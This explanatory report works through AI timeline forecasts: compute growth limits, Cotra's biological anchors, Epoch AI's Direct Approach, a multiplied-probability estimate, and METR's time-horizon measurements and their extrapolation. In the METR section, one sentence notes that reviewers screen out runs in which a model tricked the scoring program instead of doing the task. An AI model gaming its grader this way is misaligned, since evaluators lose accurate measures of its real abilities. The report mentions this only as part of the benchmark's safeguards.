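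Energy is the other difficulty. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank transistors, so a chip could hold more of them without running hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the 2000s because transistors at very low voltage don't switch off properly. *AI in 2030* cites this breakdown as an example of how progress in AI chips could stall early, but reports no sign of such a stall yet.

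Thermodynamics also limits how efficient chips can become, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap, because a single operation on two numbers involves many bits, each switch needs far more than the minimum energy to work reliably, and moving numbers along wires also uses energy.

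The practical estimate is far smaller. *AI in 2030* cites a 2023 theoretical analysis that found chips could improve at least 50-fold further. Counting from 2025, a 50-fold improvement would take about 13 years at 35% a year, or ten years at 49%, so either rate would exhaust it before 2045. If chips improved by 49% a year and then stopped at exactly 50-fold, late in 2035, projected compute growth to 2045 would fall from 250,000-fold to about 5,000-fold. But 50-fold is a lower bound, and chips could keep getting cheaper after they stopped improving.

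Different hardware could move these limits. Chips that calculate inside their own memory would save much of the energy that current designs spend moving numbers around, and optical links could do the same for traffic between chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum. These approaches are still unlikely to succeed for training large models, which developers do on conventional digital chips. But specialized versions of conventional chips are already bringing gains. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, a difference that a projection in FLOP would not show.

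### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and the compute that OpenAI used for research and training grew exponentially at steady rates.

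Their model has two parts. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, and so on algorithmic efficiency *A* as well as training compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*, but ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while, efficiency settles into growing in proportion to experimental compute:

growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *E*

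Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If companies split their research compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, then:

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

The remaining term, ε, is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute when methods stay the same. Since *Y* and research compute both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to about 28.

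Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, models complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

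Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant ε on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in size. A single slope fitted both families well, but the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. When they included that tapering in the forecast, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They don't consider the test decisive, and two families are little evidence for a law that has to hold into the 2030s.

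Events have also weakened the paper's starting point. The time horizon has doubled every four months since 2024, although compute growth has not sped up to match, so something besides compute has been driving it. According to Wiblin, the best models in July 2026 often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, they would reach one-month tasks in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth starts. The paper's dates are less useful than its general point that progress after a slowdown depends on how much compute growth remains.

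The paper's derivation explicitly assumes that compute is the only limit on algorithmic research. Under this assumption, a million AI researchers would not speed up progress without more chips for their experiments. This rules out a self-sustaining software loop, in which AI keeps improving its own methods on the same hardware, so the forecast holds only until such a loop begins, if one ever does. Including human researchers in the derivation changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

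### What a slowdown does to a forecast

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that if each increase in compute gives developers another chance of reaching AGI, they get most of their chances while compute is growing fast. He wrote that compute can't keep growing more than fourfold a year past the end of the decade and that the easy improvements in algorithms will run out too, so after 2030 "the yearly probability of AGI craters." If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he thinks the world could stay fairly normal into the 2040s.

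A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute brings a 20% chance of AGI, provided that it hasn't arrived already. (The 20% is only for illustration.) Starting at the end of 2026:

| Growth in training compute | 25% point | Median | 75% point | No AGI by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | 5% |
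| Fivefold until the end of 2030, then 1.49-fold | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 | 30% |

The slowdown cuts the yearly chance of AGI from 14% to 4%. The median barely moves, but the range widens from seven years to 22, and the chance that AGI comes after 2045 rises sixfold. Two forecasters who agree on how hard AGI is could therefore give medians about a year apart but disagree sharply about the 2040s, because only one of them expects ASML to keep up.

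The real curve would be less abrupt. Companies would keep adding chips even if their spending stopped rising, and forecasters who think AGI needs much more compute than current models use would expect the yearly chance of reaching it to rise toward 2030 before falling. Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, expects this kind of peak, with the chance dropping substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032. He puts roughly 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036 and 30% on everything else, but says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

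### Could AI lift the limits itself?

AI could itself remove these bottlenecks by designing better chips, planning power plants and running the robots that build them. Even without robots, trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for many factories, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years.

Automation by AI probably won't help much in the short run. Dean assumed very rapid AI progress and still expected AI-designed chips to add little by 2027, with the average new chip 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 instead of 2.2 times. Chip factories also take years to build and equip, and ASML's machines alone arrive 12 to 18 months after they are ordered. Automation that began in 2030 would have to shorten that whole process to raise output much before the mid-2030s. Epoch AI accepts that robots and AI planning could speed up construction, but calls this very speculative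 and still expects a slowdown.

The argument that AI could help expand computing power is much stronger for the 2040s, since 15 years is enough time to build several generations of factories. But the help has to come from AI that already works well. The late tail of the forecast consists of futures in which AI has fallen short of AGI for a long time, and in many of those it will also be mediocre at designing chips and worse at construction. Narrower tools might still speed up construction in such futures, which would make the tail thinner, but they would have to help a great deal to restore anything like fivefold growth.

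## Forecasts built on how much computing power human-level AI needs

To predict a date for human-level AI from a projection of computing power, forecasters must also estimate how much computing power is needed to train such a system. That requirement falls as methods improve, while the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the year when a developer can first afford more than the required amount.

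That is only the year when a developer could afford the training run. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, describes compute as a proxy that is useful because it is concrete. A developer might find a cheaper method years earlier, or have enough compute but lack the right data.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. In a 1998 article he raised the figure to 10¹⁴ and expected suitable machines in the 2020s. He extrapolated from the retina, whose job engineers understood fairly well. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does, and the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina.

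Moravec's estimate covers only hardware. He expected software to keep pace because AI programs had improved when researchers got faster computers, but the retina calculation doesn't show that it would.

Ray Kurzweil's argument for 2045 alternates between claims about hardware and claims about intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that the brain performs up to 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020. He then made a claim about intelligence that a price trend can't support, predicting that scientists would scan the brain in enough detail to copy its methods, giving machines human-level intelligence by 2029.

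Kurzweil's 2045 date also comes from a hardware projection. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s, equal to the computing power of 10 billion human brains. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing at that price, each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He called this point the singularity, assuming that a billion times as much computing power would mean vastly more intelligence.

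Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in 25 years requires computing per dollar to grow 2.5-fold a year. Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to rise, but at the recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, the increase would take 58 years, until about 2078. His 2045 date therefore looks decades too early as a hardware forecast, but this hardly affects his 2029 date for human-level AI, which depended mostly on software.

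### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Modern AI systems also have to learn their abilities, which takes far more computing power. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) therefore estimated the compute needed to *train* transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based each estimate on something in biology, which she called an anchor.

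Three of her six anchors use the same formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computing the model does for each second of experience. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and she multiplied this by ten because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. *D* is the number of training examples, which she estimated from the model's size. A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and she assumed the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8.

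*H* is the horizon, or how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on what it did. When a model predicts the next word, it finds out almost at once whether it was right. A model learning to run a research project might have to wait months. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long cases. The medium case has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her result for it implies around 10¹⁴ training examples:

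10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
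| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in hours to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with a nervous system doing 10,000 FLOP a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. On these assumptions, their nervous systems did about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total over 10¹⁶ seconds.

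At the other end, the lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does by age 32, which is only about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do to learn the same thing. She still found the anchor hard to believe. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if ten or a hundred times that were enough for TAI, some rich company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to anything below 10²⁷, which raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸.

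She used similar reasoning against the genome anchor. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so if genome size determined how much computing power learning takes, about $2.25 million would have been enough to train a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build such models and hadn't succeeded.

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She saw the long-horizon case as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it or something cheaper would work. Together, the weights and her projections of affordable compute gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. For TAI itself, she rounded the median to 2050.

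In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median for TAI to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she had been picturing a model that could do nearly all remote work, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could then automate everything else. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made short horizons look more plausible. Her distribution narrowed as well, with the gap between her 10% and 60% points shrinking from 32 years to 24.

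Readers noticed how sharply Cotra's yearly probability of transformative AI (TAI) fell, from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the boom in spending couldn't continue indefinitely without producing TAI. Dwarkesh Patel later made a similar argument about the 2030s.

### Working out a crossing date

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's inputs. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and in 2022 she estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Together, these estimates imply that $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025.

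The medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and Cotra expected better methods to halve it every two to three and a half years. At one halving every three years, it would fall to about 10³⁴ FLOP by 2025. The remaining gap is a factor of 2.5 million, or 21 doublings.

Three trends narrow this gap. Spending doubles every 2.5 years, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and the amount of computing needed halves every three years. Together they narrow the gap by 1.13 doublings a year (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.33), so it closes after about 19 years, in 2044. Cotra's full model gives a later median, mainly because all three trends eventually level off.

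If the true requirement is *k* times higher and the gap closes by a factor of *g* each year, the crossing moves by:

extra years = log *k* ÷ log *g*

In this projection, the gap between available and required computing power shrinks by a factor of 2.2 each year. If the requirement were 1,000 times higher, available computing power would reach it about nine years later, in 2053. If it were 1,000 times lower, that would happen in 2035.

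Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute gives a similar result for the 2040s. Projected compute passes the median of Cotra's anchors in August 2046, with a 95% interval of June 2039 to July 2060, even though the projection leaves out improvements in methods. It grows about 700-fold between 2040 and 2050, so a factor of 1,000 again corresponds to roughly a decade.

This is why such forecasts can give a usable date even from a very poor estimate of the requirement. An error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only about ten years. The growth rate is very important because it determines how many years each factor of 1,000 represents.

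### A requirement from scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which does without biology and estimates the requirement from the way language models improve with size. It uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^0.34 + *B* ÷ *D*^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the model's number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. *A* and *B* are constants. As a model grows, its loss approaches *E*, and its writing becomes harder to distinguish from a person's.

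Epoch AI proposed a test in which a judge reads text from either a model or a human expert and has to decide which wrote it. The smaller the model's remaining error, the more text the judge needs to decide. If a model could write a whole scientific paper that judges couldn't distinguish from a real one, it could probably do scientific work, which would be transformative.

Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate the task length and the judge's skill. Staff put the task length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval) and guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect one. Epoch AI treated the resulting compute requirement as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers word by word. It therefore moved every estimate toward 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP became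 10³⁰.

This method's estimate of the compute required is about as uncertain as Cotra's, though the method looks more exact. If developers divide compute sensibly between model size and data, the scaling law implies that the remaining error is inversely proportional to compute raised to a power of only about 0.15. Fooling the judge for ten times as long therefore takes about 3 million times as much compute. The top of the staff's interval for the length of text is 111 times the bottom, which corresponds to 13 orders of magnitude in compute, the same as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Pulling the estimates toward 10²⁵ reduces this range to between nine and ten orders of magnitude.

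With its default inputs, the model gave a median of 2036 for TAI and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI later made several changes, including assuming faster growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. The published version now has a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. Its 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI presents these results as extrapolations of trends, not as its staff's overall opinion.

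### What happens with other people's inputs

In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and experts answered questions about several of the trends these models use. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put their answers into both models without changing the compute requirement.

| Model | Inputs | Median for TAI | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra's | 2050 | 46% |
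| Biological anchors | Superforecasters' | about 2090 | 20% |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI's | 2036 | 70% |
| Direct Approach | Experts' | 2052 | 49% |
| Direct Approach | Superforecasters' | 2065 | 38% |

Assumptions about spending made the most difference in both models. Cotra expected the cost of the largest run to double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied 8.4 years. Epoch AI's default was for spending to grow 34% to 91% a year, compared with the superforecasters' 6% to 11%.

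The low spending forecasts proved wrong almost immediately. The superforecasters expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $61 million. Grok 4 cost $500 million, which is 14 times the superforecasters' figure and half of what Cotra had predicted for 2025. The dates of 2065 and 2090 therefore deserve little weight.

The superforecasters themselves were far more sceptical than either of these results. They gave TAI, defined for them as world output growing more than 15% in a year, a 3.75% chance by 2070, and AGI, under a looser definition, 13%. With their inputs, the biological anchors model gives TAI about a 35% chance by that year and the Direct Approach gives it 53%. Most of their disagreement with the models therefore came from doubts that enough compute would lead to TAI, or that AI would make the economy grow so fast,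 rather than from their views on chips or budgets.

### Multiplying the steps

In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, compute is only part of a longer list of things that have to go right. The essay was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the event into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had already happened:

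| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| The world greatly expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
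| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't stop it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, partly because the definition of transformative AGI is very demanding. The AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and must already be in use on a large scale. This is closer to the full automation of labor than to the cognitive AGI of most forecasts.

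Multiplying the chances of each step is valid even when the steps are linked, provided each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. That assumption is hard to apply consistently. Suppose that half of all possible futures are fast, with a 90% chance of success at each of five technical steps, and half are slow, with a 20% chance at each. Each step then has a 55% chance of success overall, and multiplying the five 55% chances gives 5%. The true chance that all five succeed is 30%, because the successes occur together in the fast futures.

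Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and adjusted for it in places, for instance by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. But their 16% for running costs still looks too low as a conditional estimate. They put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second and thought that AGI might need 10,000 times more or less than that. At this step, though, researchers are assumed to have already invented an AGI that learns faster than people. They could hardly have done this by trial and error if each attempt needed a machine far beyond anyone's budget, so their success would be evidence that the computing requirement is low.

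Their estimate for the brain is also 100,000 to a million times Cotra's. A model running at her figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would need about ten H100 chips at full speed, which rent for a few dollars an hour each. On her estimate, developers have nearly met the $25-an-hour target. Changing the probability of meeting it from 16% to 90% raises the final probability from 0.4% to 2.2%.

A list like this is fair only if every step is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that their steps are general enough to cover every realistic path. Robots and a huge expansion of chip production do seem necessary for automating nearly all work, but not for AI that outperforms people at desk work. Removing those two steps and assigning a 90% probability to the step on running costs gives an overall chance of 8%. The other risks also depend on timing. A war in 2038 could not prevent AGI that arrived in 2030,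 so the other risks are less likely to prevent AGI if the technical steps go quickly.

Their conclusion is therefore better supported for the event they defined than for AGI in general. Even if every technical step were certain, their five risks would cut the chance to 38%, and a forecaster who thinks governments will probably stop such a technology should give a lower figure. But the figure of under 1% depends heavily on an unusually high estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

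### Do brain comparisons constrain the date?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that the compute AGI needs depends on what researchers know. They could build it on modest hardware if they understood enough, but could otherwise waste almost any amount of compute. He also argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching them on one number is meaningless. He compared the approach to noting that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

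Yudkowsky also pointed to the record of earlier biological estimates, starting with Moravec's. In *Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's paraphrase of the dispute, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before AGI arrives, someone will publish another biological estimate putting it 30 years away. Cotra's side replied that her method would also have pointed to around 2050 if used in earlier years, so the date doesn't simply stay 30 years ahead. Her defenders added that she never claimed developers would build AGI by copying the brain's computing budget. She had asked when compute would be plentiful enough for known methods to work, and left room for routes that need less or more of it.

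The median forecast moved from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, which shortened the wait from 30 years to 18. The predictions that the median would stay at 2050 or remain a fixed number of years away have therefore not held up well.

Yudkowsky's deeper point, that biology tells us little about the requirement, has more support. In 2022 researchers found that language models train most efficiently when the amount of data grows in direct proportion to their size, faster than Cotra had assumed. The finding made it possible to get better models from the same compute, but it raised Cotra's estimate of the compute needed because she had fixed the model's size by comparing it with the brain. More efficient training should not make AGI look further away, so her method is probably measuring the wrong thing.

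A forecaster could also easily get her central estimate without much biology. Spreading probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10²⁷ FLOP (below which success would already have been likely) and 10⁴¹ FLOP gives a midpoint of 10³⁴, about a third of the medium-horizon figure. The anchors mainly supply the upper end of that range. This is useful because a forecaster can't give a median without an upper end, but it constrains the forecast much less than one might expect from six separate calculations.

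### The anchors in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander attributes Cotra's error mostly to underestimating algorithmic progress. He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

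Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She used a slower rate because she expected progress on a narrow test to be faster than progress toward transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Readers of her 2022 update were already asking about newer data that showed efficiency doubling every year.

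The mistake mattered so much because she used a single figure for the growth rate. Her distribution covered 13 orders of magnitude in the computing power required but hardly any uncertainty about the rate of progress toward it, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as Alexander's current median.

Repeating the hand calculation with recent growth rates gives a date for each anchor. If efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The calculation then assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, either indefinitely or until the end of 2030. In the second case, growth slows to 1.7-fold a year after 2030 (1.49-fold from chips and 1.15-fold from methods).

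| Anchor | Fast growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2024 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2041 |
| Evolution | 2035 | 2054 |

Corrected versions of Cotra's model give such early dates because the compute required by anchors with 65% of her original weight becomes available by 2030. If TAI doesn't arrive by then, most of the remaining probability is on the anchors that require the most compute and on "none of these", and growth in compute is likely to slow at about the same time. A 1,000-fold increase in compute takes two and a half years during the fast phase and nearly 13 years after it. The corrected model therefore has an earlier median than the original but still has a long tail of later dates.

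Alexander thinks the requirement came out about right, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the plausible one in the middle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to say with confidence that the estimate was seriously wrong, because by the same arithmetic the largest runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, still below every anchor except the lifetime one. A plausible date from the corrected model isn't evidence that the requirement is right either, since people judge the date plausible by comparing it with other forecasts.

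Alexander also says that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during *training*, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. The short-horizon view held that skills learned over seconds would carry over to longer tasks, and models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now work for hours. This is only partial evidence for that view, because developers now also train models on whole problems with much slower feedback.

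Some later forecasters have kept Cotra's comparison of required and available compute but no longer use biology to estimate the requirement. In its 2026 model, for example, the AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons for coding tasks.

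## Forecasts that extend measured AI abilities

Forecasts based on computing power depend on an estimate of how much of it human-level AI takes, and nobody knows that to within a factor of a thousand. Forecasters can avoid this problem by measuring what AI models already do and extending the trend. But they then need a test that gives informative scores to both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026, and most tests stay informative for a much shorter time.

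*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't do much better without cheating. Harder exams have replaced MMLU, but scores on one exam can't be converted into scores on another, so the trend line ends.

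### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measured the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The method starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot, takes about 30 hours. A program can score each result.

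METR then pays people to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these workers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and try to finish quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of any one very slow attempt.

Next, the model tries each task six times, using software tools. Reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is:

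chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*, and the 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it gives 80%.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. That makes *b* about 0.5. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be about eight seconds. Nobody can check this, because METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors.

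The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may always complete some of them and always fail others. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

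Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

### From two seconds to a working week

Most of the figures below come from Lee. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
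|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR originally estimated in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more and longer tasks, left that long-run figure unchanged but found faster recent growth. The horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

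Some of the change came from the new tasks rather than the models. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

One analysis of the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, rounded the recent pace to a doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. Its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had made quick gains by putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, usually on problems a computer can check), and they couldn't keep increasing its share of total computing power for long.

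The latest figures don't show the slowdown. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By Faisal's account, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. In January, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, and a week-long horizon is well above that.

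### How noisy the measurements are

METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the interval for this one model spans about 15 months of progress.

The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Without enough failures, the results show that the horizon is at least several hours but don't show clearly how much longer it could be. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, to eight or 20 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

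The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others. If those estimates are too high, recent time horizons are too long and recent growth looks too fast.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way, and that the tasks leave out things that make real work hard, such as dealing with other people or facing consequences for mistakes.

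These are serious objections to reading "12 hours" literally, but they are weaker objections to the growth rate. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error would create a false trend only if it grew with task length. The switch from measured to estimated times could cause such an error, but it would hardly be large enough to explain a rise from two seconds to many hours.

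### Extending the line

Projecting a horizon takes one formula:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

A common target is one person's working year, or about 2,000 hours. This is 125 times the longest horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026, which was 16 hours, so reaching it would take about seven doublings. That would take 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 49 months if it doubles every seven.

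| Starting point | Doublings needed | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | 7.0 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 5.6 | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 9.0 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |

The choice of growth rate affects the forecast date more than the starting point or the success rate does. But the dates all fall within about three years of each other, which is why people who extend this trend tend to expect superhuman AI soon.

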